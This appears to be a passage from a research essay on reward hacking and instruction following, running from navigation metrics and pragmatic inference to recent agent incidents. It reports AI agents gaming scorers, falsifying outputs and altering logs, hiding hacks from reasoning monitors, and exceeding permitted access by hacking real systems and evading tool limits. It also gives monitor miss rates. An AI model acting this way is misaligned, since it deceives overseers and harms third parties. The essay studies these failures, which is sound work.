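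Much larger attempts followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Within about four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to manipulate the scorer and alter records of their actions. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

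More than 7% of the agents' transcripts contained deliberately falsified outputs, but the ones the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. The agents also changed some logs without managing to alter the original transcripts. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer.

The investigation covered only that week. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents began using such message boards during training in May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The attempts to manipulate the scorer closely fit the 2018 definition, except that the scorer belonged to an evaluation. They were also less contrived than the 2018 examples, since the agents' task was to exploit other programs, not the scorer.

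### Which early remedies still work

The remedies that worked for robots and Atari agents all relied on a grader that could change during training. Developers can still change the grader when they train language models on human preferences. Gao and colleagues recommend periodically collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model, and cite Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant.

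Unlike the detector in VICE, a fixed test suite doesn't change when an agent exploits it, so the same exploit keeps working until someone finds it and rewrites the test. METR suggests that developers use a monitor to detect hacks, then patch the scoring function instead of punishing the model. METR thinks this is harder than using a penalty but more robust.

Singh and colleagues had people check the states that scored highest. METR used much the same method on RE-Bench, where a hack could produce an impossibly good score, and found real cases of hacking. The method didn't work on HCAST, because many of those tasks are pass or fail and a hack gets the same score as an honest solution. METR had to use a model to read the transcripts for those tasks. Such monitors are useful but miss a lot in complicated work. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems,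 but 42–65% on software projects.

Hiding the tests puts a coding agent in roughly the position of an Atari agent that never saw the score. In ImpossibleBench, this cut successful cheating to near zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, presumably because tests help with honest work too. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the ordinary tasks. It also stopped models from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but it couldn't stop them from writing code that detects the tests and treats them as special cases.

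Repeated feedback can increase cheating when the grader is fixed. Letting agents submit several times, with a report on the failed tests each time, raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The feedback here goes only to the agent, whereas in Atari it went to the reward model.

### What the early work did not foresee

The early agents found flaws in their detectors by trial and error. The July agents tried to work out how they were being scored, and got it partly wrong. After reading a paper about the evaluation, they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, which led to much of their effort to hide what they had done. An agent's beliefs about its grader can cause this kind of reward hacking even when the grader contains no such check. Gao and colleagues had anticipated deliberate manipulation in general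 terms in 2022, but the experiments with robots and Atari games did not measure it.

Those experiments also studied one agent at a time. In July, some agents deliberately ended their runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward has no obvious reason to do this, and we can't estimate from the early record how often agents would. Not all the agents took part; the full *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that judged the activity malicious and declined.

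Language models also write out their reasoning, which gives researchers a new way to catch hacking. METR and OpenAI ran an automatic classifier on o3's reasoning from past queries, and METR confirmed by hand that the flagged passages discussed hacking. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) adds that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. A simple shortcut might not need written reasoning, so it would be easier to miss.

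Training can take this advantage away. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google analysed a run in which training had acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

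This run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. An Atari agent had no written account of its play to censor, but training on a language model's written reasoning can remove the evidence of an exploit and leave the exploit in place. METR warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to check more carefully if obvious reward hacking disappeared.

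## Reaching the goal versus doing as told

The published rules of a test can give agents credit for ignoring an instruction, even when the grader has no bug. *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, by Peter Anderson and colleagues, introduced Room-to-Room, a set of written directions through real buildings. One of the directions tells the agent to head upstairs, walk past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway, and wait by some moose antlers. The agent succeeded if it stopped less than 3 metres from the goal, so it could get there without passing the piano and score just as well.

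Anderson and colleagues chose not to score the whole path because many of the instructions did not specify one. They had also told the crowdworkers who wrote the directions that reaching the goal was enough, even without following the marked path exactly.

The way they built the dataset made the consequences hard to see. For each start and goal, they took the shortest path through the building, about 10 metres on average, and asked people to write directions for it. An agent trained only to reach the goal would tend to take the described route anyway.

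### Taking away the words

One way to find out whether an agent uses its instructions is to withhold them. Jesse Thomason, Daniel Gordon and Yonatan Bisk did this in 2019 with single-modality baselines, agents that get only the words or only the images. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a trained Room-to-Room agent still did surprisingly well without language, although withholding either input lowered its performance in unfamiliar houses.

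Anderson and colleagues had already published an even simpler baseline. Their random agent turned to face an arbitrary direction and took five steps forward, turning right whenever something blocked it. Without reading the instructions, it succeeded 16.3% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 21.8% for their best trained network, which used both the instructions and the images. Five steps was a good guess because every route in the dataset had between four and six.

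Jain and colleagues at Google ran a similar test on a stronger agent. It reached the goal in 41.1% of unfamiliar Room-to-Room cases with full directions and 13.0% with none, so it clearly used the words. But with only the last five tokens, it reached the goal in 22.2% of cases, about a third of the gain from full directions. The end of a set of directions usually describes where to stop, as in "stop next to the bed". An agent could most easily neglect the middle, which describes the route.

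Jain and colleagues saw another sign in earlier work that the usual metrics were insensitive to whether an agent followed its instructions. Other researchers had raised their agents' scores by training them on machine-written directions, even though the middle portions of those directions often had little to do with the path. Jain and colleagues seem right about the metrics, though inaccurate directions might also help an agent in other ways, such as teaching it to recognize more places.

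### A longer route and a new score

To separate following directions from reaching the goal, Jain and colleagues built Room-for-Room. They joined pairs of Room-to-Room paths, along with their directions, where one path ended near the start of the other. The new routes averaged about 20 metres, but the shortest path from start to goal was still only about 10 metres.

On such routes, a popular metric called SPL (success weighted by path length) penalised agents for doing as they were told. It is

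SPL = S × ℓ / max(L, ℓ)

where S is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and L is the length of the agent's path. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent that went straight to the goal got a perfect 1.0, while one that stayed close to the described route got 0.17.

Jain and colleagues proposed a replacement, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). It starts with coverage, C, which measures how close the agent came to each point r on the described route:

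C = average of exp(−d(r, P) / 3) over the points r

Here d(r, P) is the distance in metres from r to the nearest point on the agent's path P, and 3 metres is the success threshold. A point the agent visited counts as 1, and a point it missed by 3 metres counts as about 0.37. If the route has length R, an agent that covered a share C of it should have walked about E = C × R metres. The final score penalises walking more or less than that:

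CLS = C × E / (E + |E − L|)

Suppose a hall, kitchen, dining room, study and bedroom form a ring in that order, each 4 metres from the next. A person tells an agent in the hall to go through the kitchen, dining room and study to the bedroom, a route of 16 metres. A door also leads straight from the hall to the bedroom.

| What the agent does | Reaches the bedroom | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the whole route | Yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
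| Goes straight through the door | Yes | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Follows the route but stops in the study | No | 0 | 0.76 |

For the agent that takes the door, the hall and the bedroom each count as 1, the kitchen and the study as 0.26, and the dining room as 0.07. Coverage is therefore 0.52, so the agent should have walked about 8.3 metres. It walked 4 metres, which lowers the score to 0.34.

CLS also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for the order in which the agent visits places. Suppose an agent starts in a hall between a kitchen and a bedroom, and is told to visit the kitchen and then finish in the bedroom. If it visits the bedroom first and finishes in the kitchen, it still covers every point and walks the right distance, so it gets a perfect CLS of 1. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that only the described route gets a perfect score, provided that route never visits the same place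 twice.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues addressed the problem of order later in 2019 with dynamic time warping, a way of matching the points on two paths in sequence. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021) describes their two metrics. nDTW scores how close the paths are under the best matching. SDTW gives the same score, but only to agents that reach the goal, so the agent that stopped in the study would score zero. *BabyWalk* (2020) reports that SDTW agreed with human preferences better than the other metrics, which suggests people cared about both the route and the destination.

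### Rewarding agents for following the route

Jain and colleagues then trained two versions of the same agent, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One got reward for moving closer to the goal and for stopping near it. The other got its reward at the end of the episode: 1 for reaching the goal, plus its CLS. These are the results in unfamiliar houses on Room-for-Room, with CLS as a percentage:

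| Agent | Directions it was given in the test | Reached the goal | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the goal | All | 28.6% | 20.4 |
| | Last five tokens | 23.4% | 20.4 |
| | None | 19.0% | 17.4 |
| Rewarded for goal and route | All | 26.1% | 34.6 |
| | Last five tokens | 18.9% | 25.3 |
| | None | 15.5% | 23.0 |
| Random walk | None | 13.8% | 22.3 |

The new reward raised CLS by 14 points and lowered the success rate by 2.5. Researchers who looked only at success would have judged the second agent slightly worse. Some of the gain in CLS is unsurprising, since CLS was part of the reward. Withholding most of the directions gave stronger evidence that the second agent followed them. The first agent got the same CLS with only the last five tokens as with the full directions, so it apparently made little use of the rest in choosing its route. The second agent's CLS fell by 9 points when it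 had only those five tokens.

The goal-trained agent even got a lower CLS than a random walk. It was mostly lost rather than taking shortcuts. It walked 32.5 metres on average, when the described routes were about 20 metres and the shortest paths about 10, and CLS penalises the extra distance. An agent has to be fairly good at finding its way before it can benefit much from a test that rewards shortcuts, so the flaw in the metric mattered less for the agents of 2019 than it would for capable ones.

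Jain and colleagues anticipated why following directions would matter, as well as reaching the goal. They argued that a robot that strays from its directions might enter "unwanted and potentially dangerous locations", and gave the example of a rescue robot whose direct path leads through an area more likely to collapse. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* suggests applying Jain and colleagues' criteria for judging paths to any instruction-following task.

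Navigation researchers only partly adopted the idea. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) introduced a dataset of 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, designed to counter known biases in earlier datasets. *HOP* (2022) notes that the dataset's instructions no longer describe the shortest path. Yet *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) lists three metrics for following the route and still uses success rate as its main metric. Zhou and Small also used the original success rule, so their results for learned rewards measure only how often agents arrived, not which route they took.

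### Finishing the task by crossing a limit

Language model agents find shortcuts well enough that the problem has practical consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It used URL-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

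Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a message that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department about a homicide. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

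It considered them much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were working on cybersecurity exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, so behaviour this serious seems to be rare.

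The false information about the simulation explains only part of what happened. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic counts it in the models' favour that they kept trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task. But they did the damage by pursuing those exercises, much as an agent in Room-to-Room could get full marks while ignoring the route it was given.

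In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had disabled the usual cyber safeguards and the task called for hacking, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

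The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the comparison in Jain's table. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier OpenAI models at completing hard tasks from start to finish without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. If OpenAI had measured only task completion, the model would have looked like an improvement.

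### Scoring limits apart from success

OpenAI could detect this decline because it tested separately whether models stayed within scope. It had reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did better on such tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Outside OpenAI, Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web agents that checks for unrequested side effects as well as success.

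The early navigation benchmark had no comparable check. A Room-to-Room agent moved between fixed camera positions in a set of photographs, and the simulator allowed only moves that a robot could make, so the agent could not damage anything. All eight metrics that Jain and colleagues compared depend only on where the agent went. In DeepMind's virtual room, the agent lost a point for choosing the wrong object, but this penalized failure at the task and did not cover harm done while succeeding at it.

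CLS would also be a poor way to score obedience to a limit. Jain and colleagues wanted small deviations to lower the score only slightly, and in their illustration an agent that stayed near the described route without ever touching it got 0.87. This is sensible for directions, but a robot told to stay out of the nursery should not get a high score if it walks through the room.

Their reward for following the route still favored reaching the goal over following it. In the five-room house, an agent that took the direct door would earn 1.34, while one that followed the route but stopped a room short would earn 0.76. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* takes the opposite position, requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used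 the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would learn this.

A reward that followed Microsoft's rule would have to do more than withhold credit for success when the agent breaks a rule. If honest failure and forbidden success both earned 0, training would have no reason to prefer the failure. Breaking a rule has to earn less, say −1. Even then, the agent gains from breaking it if the grader usually doesn't notice. With a reward of 1 for apparent success and a probability q that the grader catches the violation, the expected reward for breaking the rule is

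(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is better than the 0 for honest failure whenever q is below one half. At 42%, the lowest detection rate that Zhong and colleagues found for monitors on software projects, breaking the rule would still average 0.16, and the penalty would have to exceed about 1.4 to make honest failure the better option.

Developers can also make the forbidden action impossible, as the Room-to-Room simulator did with walls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't depend on the model learning to respect the limit, but it works only for limits that somebody thought of in advance and that a classifier can recognize.

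### When the user only wants the result

The best objection to scoring an agent on its route is that people often don't care which route it takes. Anderson and colleagues had good reason to think so, because the three people who described each path in their data gave very different amounts of detail. For one path, the shortest directions were just to leave the room, turn left and enter the first room on the left, while another writer included the office number. The writers were helping someone find a place, so most of them would presumably have been glad for the agent to take a quicker way if it knew one.

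The joined routes in Room-for-Room are especially open to this objection because nobody asked for them. Jain and colleagues joined two sets of directions that people had written separately, then treated the combined path as the only perfect answer. Their experiment is convincing evidence that the old metrics could not detect whether an agent followed its directions, but much weaker evidence of how often a real user would mind if it didn't. The same doubt applies to most work that people give to language model agents. Someone who asks for a report and suggests starting with a particular database may be happy with a good report based on other sources.

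This objection is much weaker when the instruction sets a limit. An agent wastes some time if it treats helpful directions as binding, but it may do something the user can't undo if it treats a prohibition as a suggestion. Limits also protect people other than the user. A user might be happy if an agent got data that a website charges for, but the website's owner would not be, and Claude's tip was not useful to the police department.

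The wording of an instruction doesn't always reveal whether the agent must follow the stated route or only reach the destination. The person directing Jain's rescue robot might tell it to go around by the stairwell because the corridor could collapse, while someone giving directions in an office might say the same because the stairwell is easier to find.

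## Working out what the speaker meant, and when to ask

A person who tells an agent to go round by the stairwell may not say why, but whether they would welcome a shortcut depends on the reason. Some early work therefore treated an instruction as evidence about the speaker's goal. The agent considers which goals would have led a sensible person to choose those words, and combines that with what else it knows about the speaker.

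*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an episode from the Playroom, DeepMind's set of virtual rooms full of toys and household objects, where one person typed instructions and another carried them out. The first player had to get the second to lift something. Looking at a red toy aeroplane, the first player typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The second player went to the table, found a blue keyboard near it, and lifted that. The researchers counted this as a success, although the first player had presumably meant the aeroplane. The instruction was underspecified because several outcomes satisfied it and the speaker probably didn't want all of them.

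### What the speaker could have said instead

The rational speech acts model, which Goodman and Frank describe in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, uses probability to work out what a speaker meant. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only which objects the words fit. It then imagines a speaker who chooses words to inform that listener, and finally a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker's choice. In formulas close to those in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018), these are:

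literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 1 if the words u are true of w, and 0 if not

speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(log L₀(w | u) − cost(u))

pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

Here w is the object the speaker wants, P(w) is how probable that object was before the speaker spoke, and cost(u) is the effort of saying u. The speaker prefers words that lead the literal listener to the right object and take little effort to say.

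Suppose the aeroplane and the keyboard are equally probable at first and all phrases cost the same. The literal listener hears "the object next to the magenta table" and splits 50/50, since the phrase fits both. Now suppose the speaker has no short name for the aeroplane but could call the other object "the keyboard". A speaker who wants the keyboard can choose between a phrase that identifies it with certainty and one that identifies it half the time, so the model gives those phrases weights of 1 and ½. After scaling, the speaker's probabilities are:

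| | "The keyboard" | "The object next to the magenta table" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker wants the keyboard | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Speaker wants the aeroplane | 0 | 1 |

The pragmatic listener compares the two entries in the last column and gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, that the speaker meant the aeroplane. If the model penalises the long phrase by one unit more than "the keyboard", a speaker who wanted the keyboard would be even less likely to use it, and the probability rises to about 87%.

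The result depends heavily on what the listener assumes the speaker could have said. If the speaker could just as easily have said "the aeroplane", both rows of the table look alike and the listener is back at 50%. The real players sometimes had extra prompts, such as one to refer to objects by colour. A player following that prompt might mention the magenta table whichever object they wanted, so a listener who didn't know about the prompt would read too much into the phrase.

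The listener can also use evidence other than words, such as where the speaker is looking. If people are four times as likely to look at an object they are about to ask for as at one they aren't, seeing the speaker look at the aeroplane would raise the odds that they want it from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

### Pragmatic reasoning over whole routes

The aeroplane example has two possible meanings, whereas a set of directions can fit a huge number of routes. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, made the calculation manageable by training two kinds of network. A base listener turned directions into actions, and a base speaker described actions in words. The listener proposed up to 40 action sequences, and the speaker scored how likely a person would be to describe each one with the given directions. The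 system chose the sequence a with the highest value of

P_speaker(d | a)^λ × P_listener(a | d)^(1 − λ)

where d is the directions and λ sets how much weight the speaker's score gets.

One of their examples is the instruction "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The base listener passed two objects but walked too far, ending at a sofa. A person describing that route would probably have said "go to the sofa", so the pragmatic listener stopped earlier.

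Fried and colleagues tested this on SAIL, a benchmark of virtual hallways, and on three tasks that involve rearranging objects. The SAIL ranges cover two ways of setting the agent's starting direction:

| Task | Base listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL, one sentence at a time | 59.6–68.4% | 64.4–71.6% |
| SAIL, whole routes | 13.5–24.8% | 24.5–34.1% |
| Mixing coloured liquids | 69.7% | 72.0% |
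| Moving figures around a scene | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Arranging shapes | 69.6% | 69.6% |

The gains were largest on whole routes, where one misreading can ruin everything after it. A group of ten listeners and ten speakers beat a group of twenty listeners on every task in the comparison, so the gains didn't come simply from using more networks.

The same method helped much more when the machine gave the instructions. People correctly followed 29% of the base speaker's directions for mixing liquids and 75% of the pragmatic speaker's. For arranging shapes, they correctly followed 88% of the pragmatic speaker's directions and 66% of those written by people. The listener probably gained less because people who write directions already try to avoid confusing their readers, which leaves the listener less to work out.

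### When a question is worth its cost

The system that Fried and colleagues built always acted on its best guess. To decide whether a listener should ask instead, let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

(1 − p)L > q

The pragmatic listener in the Playroom has a 25% chance of error, so it should ask when a mistake would be more than four times as bad as asking. The literal listener has a 50% chance of error, so it should ask when a mistake would be more than twice as bad. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the speaker's time. Lifting the keyboard by mistake wastes a few seconds, well below the pragmatic listener's 40-second threshold, so it should lift the aeroplane without asking. If the instruction were to throw the object away, it should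 ask.

The listener may also misunderstand the answer. If the chance of that is 10%, asking reduces the risk of error only from 25% to 10%, so it is worthwhile only when a mistake would be at least about 6.7 times as bad as asking. Overconfidence is a worse problem. A listener that is 95% sure but right only 75% of the time won't ask until a mistake would be 20 times as bad as asking. Better inference reduces the need for questions only if the listener has a realistic idea of how often it is wrong.

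Winograd's SHRDLU asked about "on top of" because the phrase had two meanings, without considering how serious a mistake would be. That is reasonable for a program on a screen, but a user would soon get annoyed at having to answer a question about every ambiguous phrase.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a more general account of why a machine would try to learn what a person wants. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts as if alone, which rules out teaching. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. Because the robot's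 reward depends on θ, the robot has a reason to learn more about θ, and the human has a reason to help.

In one worked example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human likes staples slightly more and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that staples are clearly better and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

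An instruction can serve the same purpose as the paperclip. It takes the speaker a little effort, which is worthwhile if it improves what the robot does next. The framework also covers questions from the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot asking what a button on a coffee machine is for. In their experiment, which involved no language or questions, a simulated human demonstrated routes on a grid, and the robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to be informative than from ones that earned the most reward. They also point out that the best joint strategy assumes the human and robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which real users and robots can't.

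### When obedience loses to a guess about preferences

If a robot can infer what a person wants, it may conclude that an order is a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied whether the robot should obey anyway. In their model, a human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is how good the action is for the human and a larger β means more mistakes. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human values, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

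They measured the autonomy advantage, the extra reward the robot gets by using its own judgement:

Δ = average of R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never has a negative Δ, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. Δ is never negative because the best robot could always choose to obey, and it departs from an order only when it correctly expects to do better. The theorem assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might want.

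The case for disobedience can fail when that assumption is false. Suppose a household robot compares routes only by time and energy, and assumes that people want less of both. Its owner tells it to go around a rug that has wet paint on it. The robot can't represent any reason to prefer the longer route, so it decides that the owner has made a mistake and walks across the rug. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have. Some had a negative Δ and would have done better by always obeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still had a positive Δ.

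Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect that its model is missing something. One version of their robot estimates a person's preferences by finding those that make the orders so far most probable. It should follow nearly any first order, because some set of preferences usually makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused too many, its model probably lacks something, and it continues to obey. This robot did better than the version without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

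The robot in this model can obey or disobey, but it can't ask why. A question about the rug would have taken little time, but the rule for asking wouldn't have prompted one, because a robot that has no concept of wet paint puts the chance that it is wrong at close to zero. Asking works well when the agent knows the possible meanings and can't decide between them. When the agent's model leaves out the right meaning, the agent needs some other reason to stop, such as a default of obeying orders it can't explain.

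These results come from simulated humans whose mistakes follow a simple formula, so designers can't use them to decide how often a real robot should overrule its owner. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. That advice applies especially to instructions that set limits, because the agent's model may not include the reason for the limit.

### Early agents that asked for directions

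Around the same time, navigation researchers trained agents to ask for help. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), an agent in photographed houses was given requests such as "find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". It could ask a simulated adviser for help a limited number of times, and the adviser replied with the next few moves, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left".

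The agent learned when to ask for help by imitating a teacher that could see the map. The teacher asked for help when the agent had strayed too far from the shortest path, had stayed in one spot too long, or was at the goal but about to walk on. It also asked for help when the agent was "confused", meaning that the probabilities it gave to its possible moves were nearly equal. Finally, it asked for help when the agent had at least as many requests left as steps, because the budget was fixed and unused requests had no value.

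In Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, the adviser gave directions in ordinary English, taken from Room-to-Room, along with a picture of where to stop. It was available only in certain places and knew only some of the routes. These are the success rates in unfamiliar houses:

| When the agent asked | *Vision-based Navigation* agent | *Help, Anna!* agent | Requests per task in *Help, Anna!* |
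|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random | 25.1% | 37.1% | 6.8 |
| On a fixed rule | 20.0% | 34.4% | 7.1 |
| When it had learned to | 34.5% | 47.5% | 5.8 |

The fixed rule in the first study was to use up all the requests at the start, and in the second it was to ask after every five steps. Both learned policies beat every simple rule, and the second did so with fewer requests. Nguyen and Daumé later found that chance had affected the agent's behaviour in their test, but they report that their conclusions held when they reran it with a stricter method. Most of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the help, since an agent that followed the adviser's directions perfectly would have succeeded 83.6% of the time.

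These agents could say that they were lost, but they couldn't ask what the user meant. They didn't need to, because finding any pillow in any bedroom counted as success. If a user had wanted the blue pillow from the guest room, the agent couldn't have learned that by asking for directions. Both studies left asking questions in natural language to future work.

Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, came closer to that problem. They collected 2,050 typed conversations between pairs of people. One person searched a house for a room, using a hint such as "the goal room contains a plant". The hint was ambiguous because the house had two to four objects of that kind. The other person could see the next five steps of the shortest path and answer questions. Conversations averaged about three questions and answers. Many questions were very general, and the researchers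 classed 22.7% of the searchers' messages, such as "Ok, now where?", as empty of content.

Thomason and colleagues trained an agent on this data to read the conversation so far and predict where to walk, but it never asked questions. In unfamiliar houses, it got 2.35 metres closer to the goal when given the full conversation and 1.90 metres closer when given only the name of the object. An agent that took the shortest path to the training target got 9.76 metres closer. They hoped to train a second agent to answer questions so that the first could learn to ask them.

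Later datasets moved in that direction. A 2022 survey, also titled *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, lists DialFRED, which lets an agent ask questions while doing ALFRED's household chores. The survey's example of a question about what the user wants is whether the agent should bring the banana from the refrigerator or the apple from the table. *DialNav* (2025) adds 2,231 conversations in which the guide doesn't know everything either, so both sides have to explain themselves for an answer to be useful.

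### Putting a language model inside the inference

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combined the older theory with a language model. It cites rational speech acts and the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as foundations, so those ideas clearly had influence at least up to this paper. Its system, CLIPS, observes a person moving through a grid of locked doors and coloured keys towards one of four gems. For each gem, it computes how a sensible person would plan to reach it with a helper. A small pretrained language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say, for instance, "Can you pass me the red key?" CLIPS combines this estimate with the person's movements to get the probability that each gem is the goal, then chooses the help with the lowest expected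 cost.

CLIPS can resolve a request for "the red key" when there are three red keys, because only one may be useful for reaching the gem the person is walking towards. It can also go beyond the literal request. In one case, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS picked up both. In another, it couldn't tell which of two red doors the person meant, so it unlocked the one that gave access to both of the gems the person was likely to want.

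If a helper treats its own behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, it may infer from not having moved yet that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this mistake by updating its beliefs only on what the person says and does.

The table shows the average probability each method gave to the correct gem, over 30 problems:

| Method | Probability of the correct gem |
|---|---|
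| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| People | 0.67 |
| CLIPS using only the words | 0.55 |
| CLIPS using only the movements | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, did barely better than chance, since guessing among four gems would give 0.25. This is only weak evidence that it couldn't work out what people meant, because it saw a single picture, while CLIPS had an exact description of the grid and a planning program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may have failed at the spatial reasoning and planning. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

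CLIPS never asks a question. It picks the best action given its current beliefs, so it assigns no value to an action that would only give it more information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left clarifying questions to future work, as Nguyen and Daumé had five years earlier.

### Do language model agents ask?

Pretraining gives a language model much of what Fried and Zhi-Xuan had to build. Text written by people contains many requests along with replies that show how others understood them, and a model that predicts such replies well has to infer what the speaker probably wanted. In METR's test, o3 recognised that its plan to hack a task went against the user's intention, which is some evidence that a model can do this when it acts as an agent. But the intention there was obvious, so the test is little evidence of how well o3 handles a request with two reasonable meanings.

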